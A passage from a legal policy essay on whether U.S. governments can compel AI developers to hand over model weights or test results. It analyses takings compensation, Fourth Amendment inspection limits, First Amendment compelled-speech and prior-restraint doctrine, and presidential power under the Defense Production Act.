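Legislatures could require developers to give regulators the full text in confidence, and warn developers from the start that officials may publish a particular secret if the public needs it to avoid a serious danger. *Stolfi* suggests that such a warning would make later takings claims harder to win. *Reilly* suggests that officials should have good evidence of the danger and publish only what people need to know. This exception could justify revealing how a model had helped someone carry out an attack, but it would be very hard to justify publishing the weights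 this way, because that would make the model available to everyone.

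## Could a developer block access, or only be paid for it?

The Takings Clause lets the government take private property for public use, as long as it pays. So if a developer proves that a federal demand for its weights is a taking, it will usually get money, and the agency will keep its access. State laws are easier to block, and a developer that refuses a federal demand may be able to challenge it before handing anything over.

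### Suing the federal government for money

Courts generally refuse to stop a federal taking because the owner can sue for compensation. The Tucker Act of 1887 lets people sue the United States for money over constitutional claims and broken contracts, and the Court of Federal Claims hears most of the large cases.

In *Monsanto*, the trial judge had blocked EPA from using or publishing the company's data because he thought the Tucker Act did not cover losses under the pesticide law. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding no sign in the pesticide law or its history that Congress had withdrawn the right to sue. It read the arbitration rules as requiring a company to try arbitration first, after which it could sue the government for any shortfall.

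The Court lifted the bans on both reuse and publication, even though publication permanently destroys a secret and the pesticide law provided no compensation for it. This seriously weakens a developer's argument that it needs an injunction because money can't restore secrecy.

Neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor Warner's July bill mentions payment, so by analogy with *Monsanto*, developers should still be able to sue for compensation under the Tucker Act, and a court would probably let the agency proceed. If Congress expressly barred such suits, developers would have a much stronger case for an injunction.

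The Supreme Court's rule against injunctions covers only takings "duly authorized by law." If a statute let evaluators examine weights at a developer's offices, but the agency demanded a copy, a court could block the demand for exceeding the agency's powers without deciding whether it was a taking.

### When the claim begins

Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres in Pennsylvania with a small family graveyard. In 2012 her township ordered all cemeteries to open to the public during daylight hours. She sued in federal court, but the lower courts dismissed her claim under a 1985 precedent that required owners to seek payment in state court first. Under a 2005 decision, a federal court then generally had to accept the state court's answer, so owners who followed the rule usually could not get a federal ruling on their claim.

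In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court voted five to four to overrule *Williamson County Regional Planning Commission v. Hamilton Bank* (1985). It held that an owner has a constitutional claim as soon as the government takes property without paying. Later payment remedies the violation but does not undo it.

The majority also said governments "need not fear that courts will enjoin their activities" if owners can get compensation afterward. It added that federal courts will not set aside an otherwise lawful agency action as an uncompensated taking when a Tucker Act suit offers complete relief. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, disagreed about when the violation occurs, but she also thought a government could take property first and pay later.

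Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but criticized what he called the "sue me" approach. He thinks the government must pay before or when it takes property. No other justice joined his opinion, but if a majority adopted his view, a developer could insist on payment before delivering its weights.

How much a developer can recover depends partly on when the government took its property, because the government generally owes the property's value on that date plus interest from then on. An agency can't avoid payment by deleting its copy after the developer sues. In *Knick*, the Supreme Court relied on an earlier ruling that owners can recover for a temporary taking even if the government later repeals the rule that caused it.

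### Why state laws are easier to stop

Until the 1870s, an owner usually had no way to recover the full value of property that the government had taken permanently, so courts issued injunctions ordering the government off the property. They stopped granting these injunctions once owners could sue for compensation. An injunction is therefore most likely where the owner has no reliable way to get paid.

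Getting compensation is more often a problem with states. The Tucker Act covers only the federal government, and states are generally immune from suits for money in federal court unless they consent. Knick sued under a civil rights statute that allows claims for money against towns and counties but not states. But a developer can ask a federal court to order a state official to stop enforcing an unconstitutional law, as xAI did when it sued California's attorney general.

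Musser attributes the result in *Reilly*, the tobacco case, to the Massachusetts law's lack of any procedure for compensating the companies. A state could reply that its own courts award compensation, citing the Supreme Court's observation in *Knick* that nearly every state offers such a remedy. A federal judge might then refuse an injunction and leave the developer to sue in state court. The developer would argue that states designed those procedures mainly for land and might not pay for a published training recipe. A state could avoid that objection by giving developers an express right to compensation for lost trade secrets.

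### Refusing a federal demand

The courts stopped the Copyright Office's demand for Valancourt's books, even though it came from the federal government. In *Valancourt Books, LLC v. Garland* (2023), the D.C. Circuit did not mention the Tucker Act, so it did not explain why the publisher could not hand over the books and sue for their price. The court left the remedy to the trial judge.

In 2026, the judge entered a final judgment declaring that the office's August 2018 letter violated the Takings Clause and barring the office from enforcing it, according to Copyhype (2026), a copyright law blog. The judge refused to block hypothetical future demands, Mealey's *Judge Blocks Enforcement Of Copyright Deposit Copy Requirement In Lawsuit* (2026) reported. A developer that won a similar order might therefore have to return to court when the agency asked for its next model.

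The most likely reason for the injunction is that Valancourt had not given up any books and was facing fines. It would make little sense to make a publisher pay a fine and then sue to get it back. The Supreme Court had also let the Hornes, the raisin growers, use the Takings Clause as a defense against their fines, but partly because it read the farm statute as barring them from suing under the Tucker Act.

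A developer could try the same approach by refusing to hand over its weights and challenging the fines. This would be risky under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill because, at $1 million a day, a developer that lost after two years would owe at least $730 million. The government would also cite *Knick* and argue that the developer should have complied and sued for money. Most developers would probably deliver the weights under protest unless a court suspended the fines first.

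A developer that refused to hand over its model and was then denied permission to release it would have a somewhat different case. In *Koontz*, the Supreme Court said that when an owner rejects an unconstitutional condition and loses a permit, the government has taken nothing, so the Fifth Amendment does not prescribe compensation as the remedy. The developer could ask a court to set aside the denial, which would be more useful to it than payment because it would still have sole possession of its weights.

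### How courts measure the payment

Courts measure compensation by what the owner lost, which can be much less than what the government gained. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the state of Washington required lawyers to pool client deposits that were too small or short-lived to earn interest for the client after costs. The interest on the pooled money paid for legal services for the poor. The Supreme Court assumed that the state had taken the clients' interest but held, by five votes to four, that the state owed them nothing because their deposits would have earned them nothing without the pool.

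Under *Brown*, a developer might prove a taking and still collect nothing. If the NSA learned from testing a model how to stop a major cyberattack, the developer could not claim a share of that benefit. It would have to show that the test caused it a loss.

*Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) is more helpful to developers. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha and ran it for more than three years. The owner had no other plant and had to stop serving its customers. The Supreme Court held that the government had to pay the rent the plant could have earned and compensate the owner for any loss in the value of its "trade routes," meaning its established customer relationships.

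Owners usually get nothing for lost business when the government takes their land, because they can move the business elsewhere. But Kimball could hardly buy a second plant for the few years it waited to get the first one back. A developer would lose customers in a similar way if an agency took over its servers and forced it to shut down the service, but not if it kept selling access while the agency tested a copy.

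The developer could still argue that the agency should pay rent for the copy, and a recent software case shows one way to calculate it. A contractor working on military and veterans' health records made thousands of unlicensed copies of a program called TETRA during development and testing. The trial judge estimated the fee the owner and the government would have negotiated for those copies, and awarded about $12.7 million in total. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit approved that general method but threw out part of the award, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. US* (2026).

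That was a copyright case, so its method does not automatically apply to a taking. The government would also point out that developers already let CAISI test their models in return for its findings, which suggests that the going price for a test is low. The price should depend on what the agency may do with its copy. A license to test a model for 45 days is worth far less than a license to run it for every federal employee. Copyhype similarly says that possessing a digital copy of a book does not give the government the copyright owner's right to reproduce it.

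### A worked example

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer spends $2 billion building a model. It expects a profit of $10 million a day for the 300 days between the model's release and its replacement by newer models, or $3 billion before subtracting the cost of building the model. An agency takes a copy of the weights and tests it for 45 days, and a court decides that this was a taking.

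Suppose the agency keeps the secret, deletes its copy and does not delay the release. The developer earns everything it expected, so under *Brown* the award could be zero. A claim for a share of the building cost should fail because the developer had full use of its own copy throughout. Its lawyers might argue that 45 days is 15 percent of the model's commercial life and claim 15 percent of that cost, or $300 million. A claim for a license fee is more realistic. If a testing company would have paid $2 million for the same access, the award would be between zero and $2 million, plus interest.

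Suppose testing delays the release by 45 days. If newer models still replace this one on the original date, the developer loses 45 days of profit, or $450 million. If the model still gets its full 300 days of sales, only later, the developer loses just the return it could have earned on the money during the delay. At 5 percent a year, that is about $18.5 million on $3 billion of profit.

The award might not include either amount. The delay comes from the ban on releasing the model before the tests are finished, not from the agency's possession of a copy, so the developer would have to show that the ban was itself a regulatory taking. That would be difficult because courts usually treat a reasonable wait for a permit as an ordinary burden of regulation. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat 32 months of building bans near Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. The award for the delay would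 therefore probably be zero, and the developer could plausibly claim at most $450 million.

Finally, suppose a competitor gets the weights the day before release and offers a cheaper service. The developer's profit falls from $10 million to $4 million a day, which costs it $1.8 billion over 300 days. If the law authorized the agency to give that competitor the weights, $1.8 billion would be a reasonable starting point for the award. A court would reduce it because the profits were uncertain and would have come in over many months. If the weights leaked because an employee was careless, the developer might get nothing under the Takings Clause.

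### Why a negligent leak may not count

The Tucker Act excludes claims "sounding in tort," meaning claims for negligence and other private wrongs. To prove a taking, an owner generally must show that the government intended to interfere with the property, or that the interference was the natural result of something it authorized. If an employee ignores the agency's rules and leaves an unencrypted drive in a taxi, the loss looks like an accident rather than a taking.

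A developer would have a better takings claim if the agency knew that hackers had broken into its network and put the weights there anyway. The developer could argue that the theft was the predictable result of an official decision. The government would answer that even a reckless security decision is a tort rather than a taking.

The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits against the United States, but not for the negligence of independent contractors, who might well be running the tests. It also bars suits over officials' policy judgments, and the government might argue that choosing how to store the weights was one. The developer could sue a careless contractor directly, but few contractors could pay $1.8 billion.

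A written contract would help the developer more. The Tucker Act covers breach of contract, so if the agency agreed to encrypt the weights and failed to, the developer could sue without proving a taking. But the contract would have to be binding, and the government would probably want to cap its liability.

Some other losses fall outside a takings claim even if the agency acts deliberately. Under *Monsanto*, for example, a company has no takings claim for sales it loses because customers learn of its product's dangers. If one report revealed both a danger and a training method, a court would have to separate the sales lost because of the danger from those lost because a competitor copied the method.

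### Valuing weights that age quickly

When the government takes property for its own use, courts usually base compensation on the property's market value. But companies rarely sell the weights of their best closed models, so a court would have few prices to compare. Training cost is a poor substitute because a failed model can cost as much as a successful one, and a competitor may be able to build an equally good model for less a year later.

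Courts have some flexibility in how they measure compensation. In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), a Michigan county had assessed a home at $194,400 but sold it at auction for $76,008 to collect a tax debt of $2,241.93. The Supreme Court based the owner's compensation on the auction price, provided the sale was fair, and repeated that courts may use another measure when market value is "too difficult to find." A judge could cite that principle to justify estimating a license fee for model weights, although a tax sale differs from a model test in most other ways.

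The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fair Market Value Compensation for Takings is Often too Little* (2026) criticizes *Pung* and argues that even full market value often leaves owners with uncompensated losses. This could happen to a developer that would not sell its weights at any price because they reveal how it is building its next model. A court would probably still award only what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

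The date of valuation could matter more than the method. In the example, a leak just before release costs the developer $1.8 billion. The same leak 240 days after release would cost $360 million, because only 60 days of sales at $6 million a day would remain. The model might earn nothing by the time the case reached trial, but the developer could still recover because the court would use the value on the date of the taking.

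A court that sets the fee afterwards risks relying on hindsight. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, the Federal Circuit held in the TETRA case that the trial judge was wrong to consider the government's later decision to stop using the software. The parties could not have foreseen that decision at the time of the hypothetical fee negotiation. If a court applied the same rule to model weights, it could consider that frontier models usually become outdated quickly, but not a competitor's surprise breakthrough a month after the negotiation date.

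The risk of theft creates a similar difficulty. If the agency's copy has a 1 percent chance of causing the $1.8 billion loss, a buyer might pay $18 million less for the model on the day the agency receives its copy. The government would dispute the 1 percent estimate and argue under *Brown* that a risk that never materialized cost the developer nothing.

### Writing a price into the law

Congress could avoid some of these disputes by creating its own valuation procedure. Musser recommends this, arguing that it makes courts less likely to strike down a whole statute or second-guess the amount paid. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that companies had to use the pesticide arbitration system before suing the government, but found it too early to rule on whether the system was constitutional. Musser therefore slightly overstates the ruling when he says the Court "blessed" the system.

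Musser's advice is most valuable for states, where a reliable way for developers to get paid could remove the main reason for an injunction. Developers can already seek compensation from the federal government under the Tucker Act, so a special compensation procedure would do less to protect a federal law. The procedure could still save years of litigation, and Congress may require developers to use it before they go to court.

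A good procedure would set the valuation date in advance and have independent experts confidentially estimate the developer's loss. It could pay a fixed rate for computing time and decide larger claims case by case. It should also require the agency to record every copy and use. In the TETRA case, the trial court sanctioned the government for destroying evidence. A developer would also find it hard to price a license without knowing how many copies the agency had made.

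Congress could not make the experts' figure final if it was too low, because courts decide what compensation the Constitution requires. A developer would need a right to sue for the difference. The government would also have to budget for the payments. The cost might be small for ordinary confidential testing, but it could be enormous if Congress wanted agencies to share weights with private companies or use them in place of commercial services.

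## What limits come from search, speech and presidential power?

A developer that proves a federal taking usually gets money, while the agency keeps its access. To stop the demand itself, a developer could argue that the government is conducting an unreasonable search, that a reporting or licensing rule violates its freedom of speech, or that the president is acting without authority from Congress. No court has applied these arguments to a demand for a model's weights, so lawyers would have to reason from cases about warehouses, hotels and steel mills.

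### Inspectors at the door

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and it protects businesses as well as homes. Norman See was convicted for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked Seattle warehouse without a warrant. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and held that inspectors generally need a warrant to enter the parts of a business closed to the public.

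The Court added that it was not questioning licensing programs that require "inspections prior to operating a business or marketing a product," and that judges would decide case by case whether those inspections were reasonable. This remark helps the government defend a law that makes testing a condition of releasing a model, although See's case did not involve a license.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment barred a workplace-safety inspector from searching the back rooms of an electrical and plumbing business without a warrant, even though a federal statute allowed it. But the Court made these warrants easy to get. An inspector doesn't need evidence of a violation if he can show that he chose the business under a neutral plan, such as one that selects industries by how many people they employ.

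AI evaluators could meet that standard fairly easily. An agency might plan to visit every developer whose model scored above a certain level on a test of hacking skills, and a judge could approve the visits without any sign that a developer had done something wrong. The Fourth Amendment would probably add some paperwork and a few days' delay to a single visit.

### Industries that inspectors can enter without a warrant

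The Court has made an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect little privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulation, and the statute must limit when, where and how inspectors search, as a warrant would.

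A developer would object that AI has no comparable history of regulation. The government can answer with *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld warrantless inspections of mines. The Court observed that if only the age of the regulation counted, new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant.

The exception for closely regulated industries has since become harder to use. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement 5–4. The majority said the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one poses a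 clear and significant risk to the public, and ordinary licensing and sanitation rules were not enough to make the industry closely regulated.

Frontier developers fit the first part of that reasoning better than hotels do, since their most capable models can help people attack computer networks. They fit the second part worse because federal law imposes almost no binding rules on how they build or release models. A court may be reluctant to treat the first AI access law as the close regulation that justifies the searches it authorizes. The government would have a better argument after several years of licensing, but it shouldn't rely on this exception for the first inspections.

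Outside the exception, *Patel* requires that a business have a chance to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker, such as an administrative law judge, before it faces penalties for refusing. The majority thought this would burden the police very little, because an officer could hand the hotel a subpoena and most owners would comply. An officer who feared that an owner would alter the records could guard them until the hearing.

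### Records in bulk

A court applied these rules to a 2018 New York City ordinance aimed at illegal short-term rentals. The ordinance required Airbnb and similar companies to send the city monthly reports on all their short-term rentals there, including the hosts' names, addresses and earnings. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of New York* (2019), Judge Paul Engelmayer, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, temporarily blocked it.

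Engelmayer held that the companies had a privacy interest in these records, partly because competitors would find them useful. He accepted that the city had a good reason to look for illegal rentals. But the ordinance required monthly records of lawful and unlawful rentals alike, without any reason to suspect a particular host. He found that such a large transfer of a company's data was probably unreasonable. The city later settled the case and narrowed its demands. The ruling does not bind other judges, but it is the closest example of a court treating a standing demand for a technology company's data as a search.

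The Supreme Court has usually been much more generous to agencies that demand records. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they had complied with an earlier order. The companies called this a fishing expedition. The Court upheld the demand, reasoning that an agency may investigate even from "official curiosity," as long as its demand is within its authority, reasonably definite and reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

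The government can also lawfully require routine reports without suspecting wrongdoing. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld a rule that banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A developer ordered to send an agency its test results each quarter would therefore have a weak Fourth Amendment claim if the order was specific and the developer could contest it before paying a fine.

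### Standing access to a model

Sending questions to a model that anyone can use is probably not a search. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a detective bought two magazines at a bookstore, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a search because the store had invited the public in. An evaluator who opens an ordinary account is in the same position. Requiring a developer to let evaluators query an unreleased model, or a version with its safeguards switched off, would probably count as a search, but a narrow one. A subpoena and a chance to object should make it reasonable.

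Stationing evaluators permanently at a developer is harder to justify under these rules, because an inspection warrant ordinarily covers a particular visit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but it licenses those plants. Congress might similarly make inspection a condition of an AI license, which would again raise the question of whether permission to release a model is a benefit the government may trade for access. Without such a licensing system, evaluators should expect to justify each visit separately.

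Weight transfer could resemble either *Airbnb* or *Morton Salt*. The government would say that it is asking for one clearly identified file that it needs for the test, not records about thousands of strangers. The developer would answer that the file lets the agency run unlimited new searches without asking again. An agency that obtained the weights in March to test for hacking skills could use the same copy in June to study how the developer had trained the model, and no judge would review the second use. The developer's argument seems better, but a statute could meet it by listing the permitted tests and requiring a new application for any others.

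A demand for records of customers' conversations with a model would be much closer to *Airbnb*, since nearly all those customers would have done nothing wrong.

The fines in the current bills create a separate problem. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer could owe $1 million for each day it waited for a judge to review a demand. Under *Patel*, the government cannot force a business to choose between obeying a demand and paying a penalty before anyone has heard its objection. Congress could easily fix this by suspending the fines until a judge rules. A Fourth Amendment lawsuit might therefore delay a carelessly drafted law for months, but Congress could repair the law without giving up any of the four kinds of access.

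### Handing over material that already exists

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. A demand for existing weights, test results or emails barely raises a compelled-speech issue, because the developer does not have to express an opinion or add anything to what its staff have already written. If an order to produce existing documents in confidence were compelled speech, every subpoena for documents would be compelled speech too.

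One important exception comes from *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state attorney general a confidential list of their largest donors. The Court did so because the rule could frighten people away from supporting unpopular causes, and the state had seldom used the lists to catch fraud. An AI developer's customers might similarly stop discussing politics or religion with a model if evaluators could read their conversations. That is another reason for evaluators to test a model with their own questions.

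### Writing new assessments

A developer has a stronger speech claim when a law makes it write something new, especially opinions. The Ninth Circuit decided two cases on this in 2024, both involving online content.

The first, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, concerned a California law that required many online businesses to assess whether their services might harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The state could see these assessments on request but had to keep them confidential. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies judge which lawful content was bad for children and then censor it on the state's behalf. The court applied strict scrutiny, a test few rules survive, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. But it said that a duty to assess other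 kinds of risk might not raise a First Amendment problem.

A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court considered a law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The attorney general would publish the reports. X, formerly Twitter, argued that the state was forcing it to take positions on controversial subjects. The court agreed that the law was probably unconstitutional where it did this.

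The D.C. Circuit had been more willing to let the government demand confidential facts. Federal law requires investment managers who control at least $100 million in certain securities to list their holdings for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). One manager considered its list a trade secret and argued that the rule unconstitutionally compelled it to speak. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the court rejected this argument for disclosure to the SEC. It did not rule on publication because the SEC had not yet decided whether to keep the list confidential.

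*Full Value* would strongly support an agency's demand for a developer's test scores in confidence. It would give less support to a demand for the developer's views, and *NetChoice* suggests that confidentiality alone is not enough to make such a demand constitutional.

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit distinguished facts from opinions more clearly in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. It covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The court let California keep requiring figures for a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys. It treated the figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a more forgiving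 test that requires a rule to directly serve a substantial interest without restricting speech much more than necessary.

WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court as saying that these emissions figures "function like product warnings in capital markets." The court also credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

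The same law would have made companies report emissions from their suppliers, customers and others they don't control. The court applied strict scrutiny to that part and found it probably unconstitutional, since companies would have to rely on other people's data or on rough estimates. It reached the same result for the second law, which requires reports on the financial risks a company faces from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that these reports call for predictions about matters such as future lawsuits and reputational damage, and for value judgments about how climate change should affect a company's plans.

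One of the three judges dissented in part, and the ruling decides only whether California may enforce the laws while the case continues. If it stands, it suggests how to write an AI reporting law. A developer's record of security breaches and its model's score on a fixed test are facts about its own operations. A required essay on whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe in the next ten years looks more like the climate-risk reports. A duty to report everything customers do with the model would resemble the failed rule on suppliers' and customers' emissions.

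Many safety assessments fall between these examples. Suppose an agency asks whether a model could help a biology student make a dangerous virus. The developer might say that the answer is a prediction, and that the danger comes from the model's words, as in *NetChoice*. The government could reply that this is an engineering question that experiments can partly answer, and that the developer need not approve or condemn anyone's ideas. That reply is persuasive, particularly if the report stays confidential, but it is weaker if the agency also asks the developer to explain how society should balance innovation against safety.

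In the climate ruling, the court faulted California partly because the state could have produced its own estimates of suppliers' emissions. An AI agency can likewise produce its own estimates by testing models. If a developer has a good objection to writing a risk report, that objection would therefore strengthen the case for query access, which doesn't require the developer to express an opinion.

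### Publishing the results

Publication requirements raise the most serious speech questions because they make the developer address the public. But the Supreme Court held in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) that the government may require sellers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some lower courts have extended this lenient test to rules with other purposes, such as health and safety. The Ninth Circuit did not decide in the climate case whether *Zauderer* applied. In xAI's pending appeal, it has another chance to decide how much protection developers have against being forced to publish facts about their models.

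A rule requiring developers to post a standard table of test scores would have a good chance of being upheld under either *Zauderer* or intermediate scrutiny. Courts would examine much more closely a rule requiring them to post a warning they disagreed with, such as a statement that their model threatened humanity. The agency could avoid the problem by publishing its findings under its own name. That would be government speech, so the developer could not claim compelled speech, although it might still have a trade secret claim.

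### Does licensing a release censor speech?

A prior restraint is an official order or licensing rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterward, because the public never learns what it missed. If a model or its output is protected speech, a law that bans release until evaluators have tested the model might be a prior restraint.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) favor laws restricting dangerous models and argue that such laws could survive a constitutional challenge. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run a model but not its weights. Engineers write algorithms in languages that other people can read, and they discuss and teach those algorithms. The weights are "instructions to a machine, not a human," and nobody discusses trillions of them one by one.

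On one view, a model is like a skyscraper, whose plans are partly expressive and partly structural. A city can regulate the fire exits even if the architect regards the whole building as a work of art. By this reasoning, an agency could demand weights without raising a speech problem, but would have to be more careful about restricting what researchers publish about their methods.

Their main authority is a case about Snuffle, an encryption program that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote as a graduate student. Federal export rules required him to get a license before publishing it online. In 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel held that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint on source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not allow judicial review.

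The *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, because the case did not involve any. Mark and Scher therefore overstate the ruling when they say the panel refused to protect object code, which they compare to weights. The panel's opinion is also not binding, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing could take place.

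Two other appeals courts have reached a middle position. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts should consider what the code can do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at the unlocking and not at any idea the program conveyed. A court following *Corley* could assume that weights have some protection and still uphold a rule aimed at a model's hacking ability.

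Developers have a stronger reply that does not depend on the weights. Keeping a model off the market also keeps people from reading what it would write. Mark and Scher accept that what a person writes with a model's help is probably that person's protected speech, and that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda. A developer could therefore argue that a licensing law burdens its customers, much as a ban on printing presses would burden authors. The government would respond that customers can use plenty of other models while evaluators test the new one, which is a good answer if the delay lasts three weeks but a poor one if the ban is permanent.

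Even a licensing rule that covers protected speech can be lawful. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state law that required films to be submitted to censors before they were shown. The Supreme Court held that a censor must quickly approve a film or go to court, must prove that the film is unprotected, and may block it only briefly before a judge rules. Mark and Scher expect licensing of AI models to survive if Congress includes procedural safeguards. They are more worried about classifying AI research as secret, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

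The rules are looser if officials do not judge content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit requirement for large events in city parks without imposing all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the park district applied it to concerts, picnics and political rallies alike. The park district needed only to give officials clear standards and let applicants go to court. On this basis, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network is fairly easy to defend, but a test of whether it gives biased answers about elections is not, and would invite the strictest review.

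The speech arguments apply more to a ban on release than to government access to the model. Warner's July bill would let a developer release its model regardless of what the NSA found, so it doesn't look much like censorship. The Senate negotiators' plan to let the government block unsafe models looks much more like censorship. If a court struck down a ban on release, the government could no longer offer permission to release a model in exchange for its weights. A developer might therefore use a speech claim to weaken the government's defense against a takings claim.

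Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, concludes more cautiously that the First Amendment may protect algorithms or outputs to some degree, but that this does not rule out regulation. The cases don't support a much stronger conclusion.

### What a president can do without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the order was unlawful, and the mills went back to their owners.

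Courts now rely mainly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Truman's order fell into the weakest category because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

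An order to hand over weights would probably fall into the second or third category unless the president could point to a statute. Congress has debated several access bills without passing one. That is weaker evidence of what Congress wants than its deliberate choice in *Youngstown*, but an order that copied a pending bill would still be easy to challenge. A developer would also benefit from the remedy in *Youngstown*, which let the steel companies keep their mills instead of giving them up and suing for their value.

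### The Defense Production Act

A president would most likely cite the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed to direct industry toward military needs. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that the law has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention." Congress must periodically renew most of the act.

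The act originally let the president requisition property under certain conditions. Truman's lawyers admitted in *Youngstown* that the government had not met those conditions, and Congress let the power lapse in 1953. This history makes it hard to argue that the act's remaining provisions implicitly allow the government to take a company's model weights.

The act still gives the president broad power to gather information. Under Section 705, the president may require reports, demand records, take sworn testimony and inspect a business's "premises or property" as necessary to administer the act. The president may also use these powers to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who refuses to comply can face up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. If a company requests confidentiality, officials may not publish its information unless the president decides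 that withholding it would harm the national defense.

President Biden used this power in an executive order of October 2023. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected the weights and how the models had performed in safety tests, but they did not have to hand over the weights. In January 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the companies were about to start submitting their test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it never finalized it.

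Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. No court had ruled on whether the act allowed the order. Biden's defenders could say that advanced AI is part of the industrial base that the act lets presidents study, and that officials can hardly plan to rely on a model without knowing whether it is safe. Critics could say that Congress wrote the act to get goods produced, not to decide whether they are safe enough for the public.

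The major questions doctrine strengthens the critics' argument. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive power over matters of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court invoked it in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) against a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student loans. Mark and Scher conclude from this doctrine and other rules of administrative law that an agency would need new legislation to license models. The doctrine should matter less for a one-time survey of test results, which is a much smaller step than a licensing system.

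### Pressure without an order

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop restrictions on military use of its models, and officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). That dispute was about using a model rather than testing it, and would have involved a different part of the act, which lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before others.

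No published federal action in 2026 appears to use the act to demand access for evaluators. The June executive order, identified in Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) as Executive Order 14409, set up voluntary reviews. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, permitting or preclearance of models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, agrees that the order formally imposes no obligations on developers. The framework that followed in August is still secret, so outsiders cannot check whether its terms match the order.

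Other events in June looked less voluntary. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the August framework voluntary "in name only." The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often opposes the administration, but its account is consistent with OpenAI's restricted release.

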